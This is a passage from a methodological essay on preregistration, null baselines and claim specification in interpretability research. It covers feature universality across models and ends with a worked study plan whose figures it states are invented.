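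Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because directions with similar variance can rotate freely when the data change. SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariances as the real data, as in one of Li's controls, would be a more direct null.

These tests mostly compare SAEs on one model. Between the two models' largest SAEs, about 11,000 latents (roughly 8 per cent) matched at a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (roughly 21 per cent) at 0.5 or above. Without a match rate set in advance as the criterion, a reader could take either figure as evidence for or against shared atoms.

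### Stricter nulls and a complete record

Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, relied on a complete record instead of a fixed plan. Over 52 rounds, an AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. It saw earlier results before proposing new hypotheses, so the list was not fixed in advance. The study recorded negative results along with positive ones, and used five increasingly strict baselines:

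| Baseline | What a result has to beat |
|---|---|
| Shuffled values | Representations with the same values in random places |
| Shuffled labels | Random labels for which gene pairs regulate each other |
| Rewired neighbours | Random neighbours, with each gene keeping the same number |
| Matched shuffle | Random labels among pairs with similar joint activity and numbers of neighbours |
| Strictest null | The highest 95th percentile from any family of nulls |

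Of 111 main hypotheses, about 27 succeeded against their first null, 21 were unclear and 63 failed. Fewer than 15 succeeded against the strictest null. If all 111 had been false and each test had a 5 per cent error rate, about six would have succeeded by chance. This is only a rough guide because the hypotheses were closely related.

One hypothesis was that genes form loops in scGPT's representation space. In lung tissue, 11 of 12 layers had significantly more loop structure than shuffled values, which a study using only that null would have reported as a strong result. With rewired neighbours as the null, none of 24 tests was significant.

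Whether the models agree also depends on the level at which they are compared. After an alignment that uses known gene pairs, the nearest gene in the other model was the right one 72 per cent of the time. But when 19 methods were used to search for gene correspondences, none got more than 1 per cent right. Kendiukhov concludes that the models agree on the overall shape of gene space but not on where each gene lies. If the plan had been only to test "whether the models agree", these results could have supported either answer.

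### What readers can verify

None of the four studies cites a public registration of its criteria, and they differ in what they committed to:

| Study | Settled before the main results | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| McCann | Four thresholds, but not all the measurements | An earlier position piece, cited without a date |
| Karl Li | A bound, two controls, a prediction rule and three comparisons | The paper's own account |
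| Peng and colleagues | Three predictions from a theory | Code, but no record of timing |
| Kendiukhov | No complete list of hypotheses | Reports on all 141 hypotheses |

Other recent papers on AI models provide stronger records of their plans. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) registered one of its studies with the Open Science Framework, an independent registry, and published a hash of the plan, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) released its plan with dated amendments and scored every prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. It also listed results that would refute its claims. Seven of these applied, and two occurred.

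By contrast, *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) states plainly that its preregistrations are local files with timestamps and hashes. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) relies on timestamps in Git, a system that tracks changes to files. Its researchers wrote a program to block publication if no earlier plan existed, but never connected it. Git takes its timestamps from the author's own computer, so they are better evidence if an outside service received the file at the time.

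Shi and colleagues have a useful rule for comparisons between models. They count a prediction as frozen only if they computed it from individual models before calculating any score between the new models. They list every preregistered prediction, including those that failed, and report the size of any clear trend that missed its threshold.

Researchers can reinterpret a comparison even after making their plan public. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) registered a comparison of true and false statements, then described it as a comparison of attested and fabricated statements after the result was known. The measure and test stayed the same, and the paper discloses the change. A universality study could similarly keep its numbers but change the level of sameness it claims.

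### The case against fixing criteria first

The strongest objection to preregistration is that much of this research is still exploratory. Nobody could have preregistered a search for high-low frequency detectors, because nobody expected them. McCann's rotation hypothesis and Li's rule also came from looking at results. *Reproducibility* (2025), which recommends preregistration for AI, notes that it can cause stress and lengthen projects, and that AI venues don't require it.

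There are good reasons not to demand a plan for every study. But Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite an older criticism that parts of interpretability research emphasize building intuition over stating falsifiable hypotheses. A researcher can do both by exploring some models and reserving others for testing the resulting hypotheses. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) kept a property only if it was stable across seeds in at least four of six development models and then in two-thirds of the held-out ones. The paper doesn't claim full preregistration, because some measurement details lacked a dated record.

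A threshold fixed in advance can still be arbitrary. Researchers can set one threshold for the decision and report results at several others, so that readers can see whether the verdict depends on a narrow choice of threshold. Makou and colleagues did this for their circuits. At the neighbouring thresholds, the share of accuracy that carried over to other word frequencies changed by at most 2.2 percentage points in one direction and 5.5 in the other.

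McCann's correlations illustrate a third problem, that a test fixed in advance can be trivial to pass. As with circuits, the remedy is to name a network that should fail and run the test on it first.

### Stating why a test supports the claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a rule borrowed from economics for papers that make causal claims about a model's internals. Each paper should:

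- say in the abstract whether its claim is causal
- name the strategy that links the evidence to the claim
- list the assumptions behind it
- test at least one of them
- explain how the conclusion would change if they were false.

They summarise the reason as "Validation is not identification." An ablation may change the output as predicted, but other mechanisms could produce the same change. Concluding that the ablated latent is responsible requires assumptions, for example that the ablation removes all of the feature and doesn't activate a backup circuit.

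In an audit of ten interpretability papers, Lin and Liu found no section devoted to such assumptions. Six papers discussed them partly and four not at all. A second audit of 30 papers also found none, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. The coders agreed on the extent of disclosure for only 57 per cent of papers. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and do not treat the results as estimates for the whole field.

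Disclosure and preregistration solve different problems. Preregistering every detail of McCann's integrated-gradients test would not have made a pass evidence about the network. Requiring an explanation of why a pass supports the claim would have exposed this.

### A complete specification

The following plan tests whether language models share an open-quotation feature, which indicates that the current token is inside a quotation that has not yet closed. Such a feature would help a model predict the closing mark. All the numbers in this example are invented.

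| What to fix | Universality claim | Mirror claim |
|---|---|---|
| Level of sameness | One direction in the residual stream tracks the feature, and the model uses it | No direction does this |
| Population | Transformers with 1 to 10 billion parameters, trained mainly on English web text | Same |
| Sample | 20 models from 20 developers, none fine-tuned or distilled from another or from a shared parent | Same |
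| Eligible units | Every SAE latent, in every layer, that is active on at least 100 test tokens | The same latents, plus any direction a linear probe can find |
| Matching rule | Subtract each latent's average activation on each token, pick the latent that best correlates with open quotations, and score it on new text | The same search, then a linear probe in every layer |
| Nulls | The full search on 20 untrained copies, and ablations of 100 other latents with similar activity | The probe on the same 20 untrained copies |
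| Positive control | Not needed if a latent passes | Add an artificial signal for open quotations along a random direction, retrain the SAE and repeat the search, ten times |
| Threshold for one model | "Present" if the correlation is at least 0.5 and above all 20 untrained copies, and ablation lowers the probability of a closing mark more than at least 95 of the 100 control ablations do | "Absent" if no latent passes, the search finds at least nine of the ten artificial signals, and the probe's accuracy is at most 2 points above the untrained average |
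| Result for the claim | At least 15 models are "present" | At least 15 models are "absent" |
| Result against the claim | At least 15 models are "absent" | At least 15 models are "present" |
| Neither | Any other result | Any other result |

The claim is about most models in the population, and 15 out of 20 is the smallest count whose 95 per cent confidence interval (51 to 91 per cent) lies entirely above half. The interval assumes that the models are independent, so the plan excludes close relatives. The artificial signals should be no stronger than a typical latent, or the positive control would be too easy to pass.

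Under the plan, any model that is neither "present" nor "absent" is undetermined. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used a related rule that counted an effect of at least 0.6 as substantial, 0.3 to 0.6 as partial, and anything smaller, or with a confidence interval that included zero, as null. The null category therefore combines small effects with imprecise measurements, but a claim of absence has to distinguish between them.

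Four of the invented models show how the rules work:

| Model | Best correlation | Highest untrained correlation | Control ablations beaten | Artificial signals found | Probe's advantage over untrained copies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.31 | 99 of 100 | Not needed | Not needed | Present |
| B | 0.64 | 0.29 | 81 of 100 | 10 of 10 | 18 points | Undetermined |
| C | 0.22 | 0.27 | Not needed | 9 of 10 | 1 point | Absent |
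| D | 0.35 | 0.30 | Not needed | 4 of 10 | 1 point | Undetermined |

Model B has a latent that tracks open quotations, but the ablation doesn't show that the model uses it. In model D, the search misses most of the artificial signals, so its failure to find a real one is little evidence that none exists. In model C, the feature counts as absent only as a direction, since the model could still represent open quotations nonlinearly.

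Suppose the feature is present in 16 models of the full sample, absent in one and undetermined in three. This result supports the universality claim, with a confidence interval of 56 to 94 per cent for the share of models that have the feature. If the counts were 12, two and six, the result would support neither claim, even though 12 is more than half of the 20 models. The researcher could still report that those 12 models have the feature, which is an existence claim. She could not lower the threshold to 12, or switch to a claim about shared information, and present the new test as the planned one.

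She should also check beforehand that the study has a good chance of producing a conclusive result. If 90 per cent of models had the feature and the search found it in 90 per cent of those, at least 15 of the 20 models would be "present" about 84 per cent of the time. If the search found it in only 60 per cent of the models that had it, the result would usually be inconclusive.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) prepared replacement wording for every claim that might fail, then scored the test data once. As a similar precaution, the researcher here could write the sentence reporting each of the three outcomes before running the search.

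To test a claim about features in general, she would replace the single feature with a random sample of latents from a reference model. She would then apply the threshold to the match rate, and she would also need a reseeding ceiling from SAEs with different starting weights.
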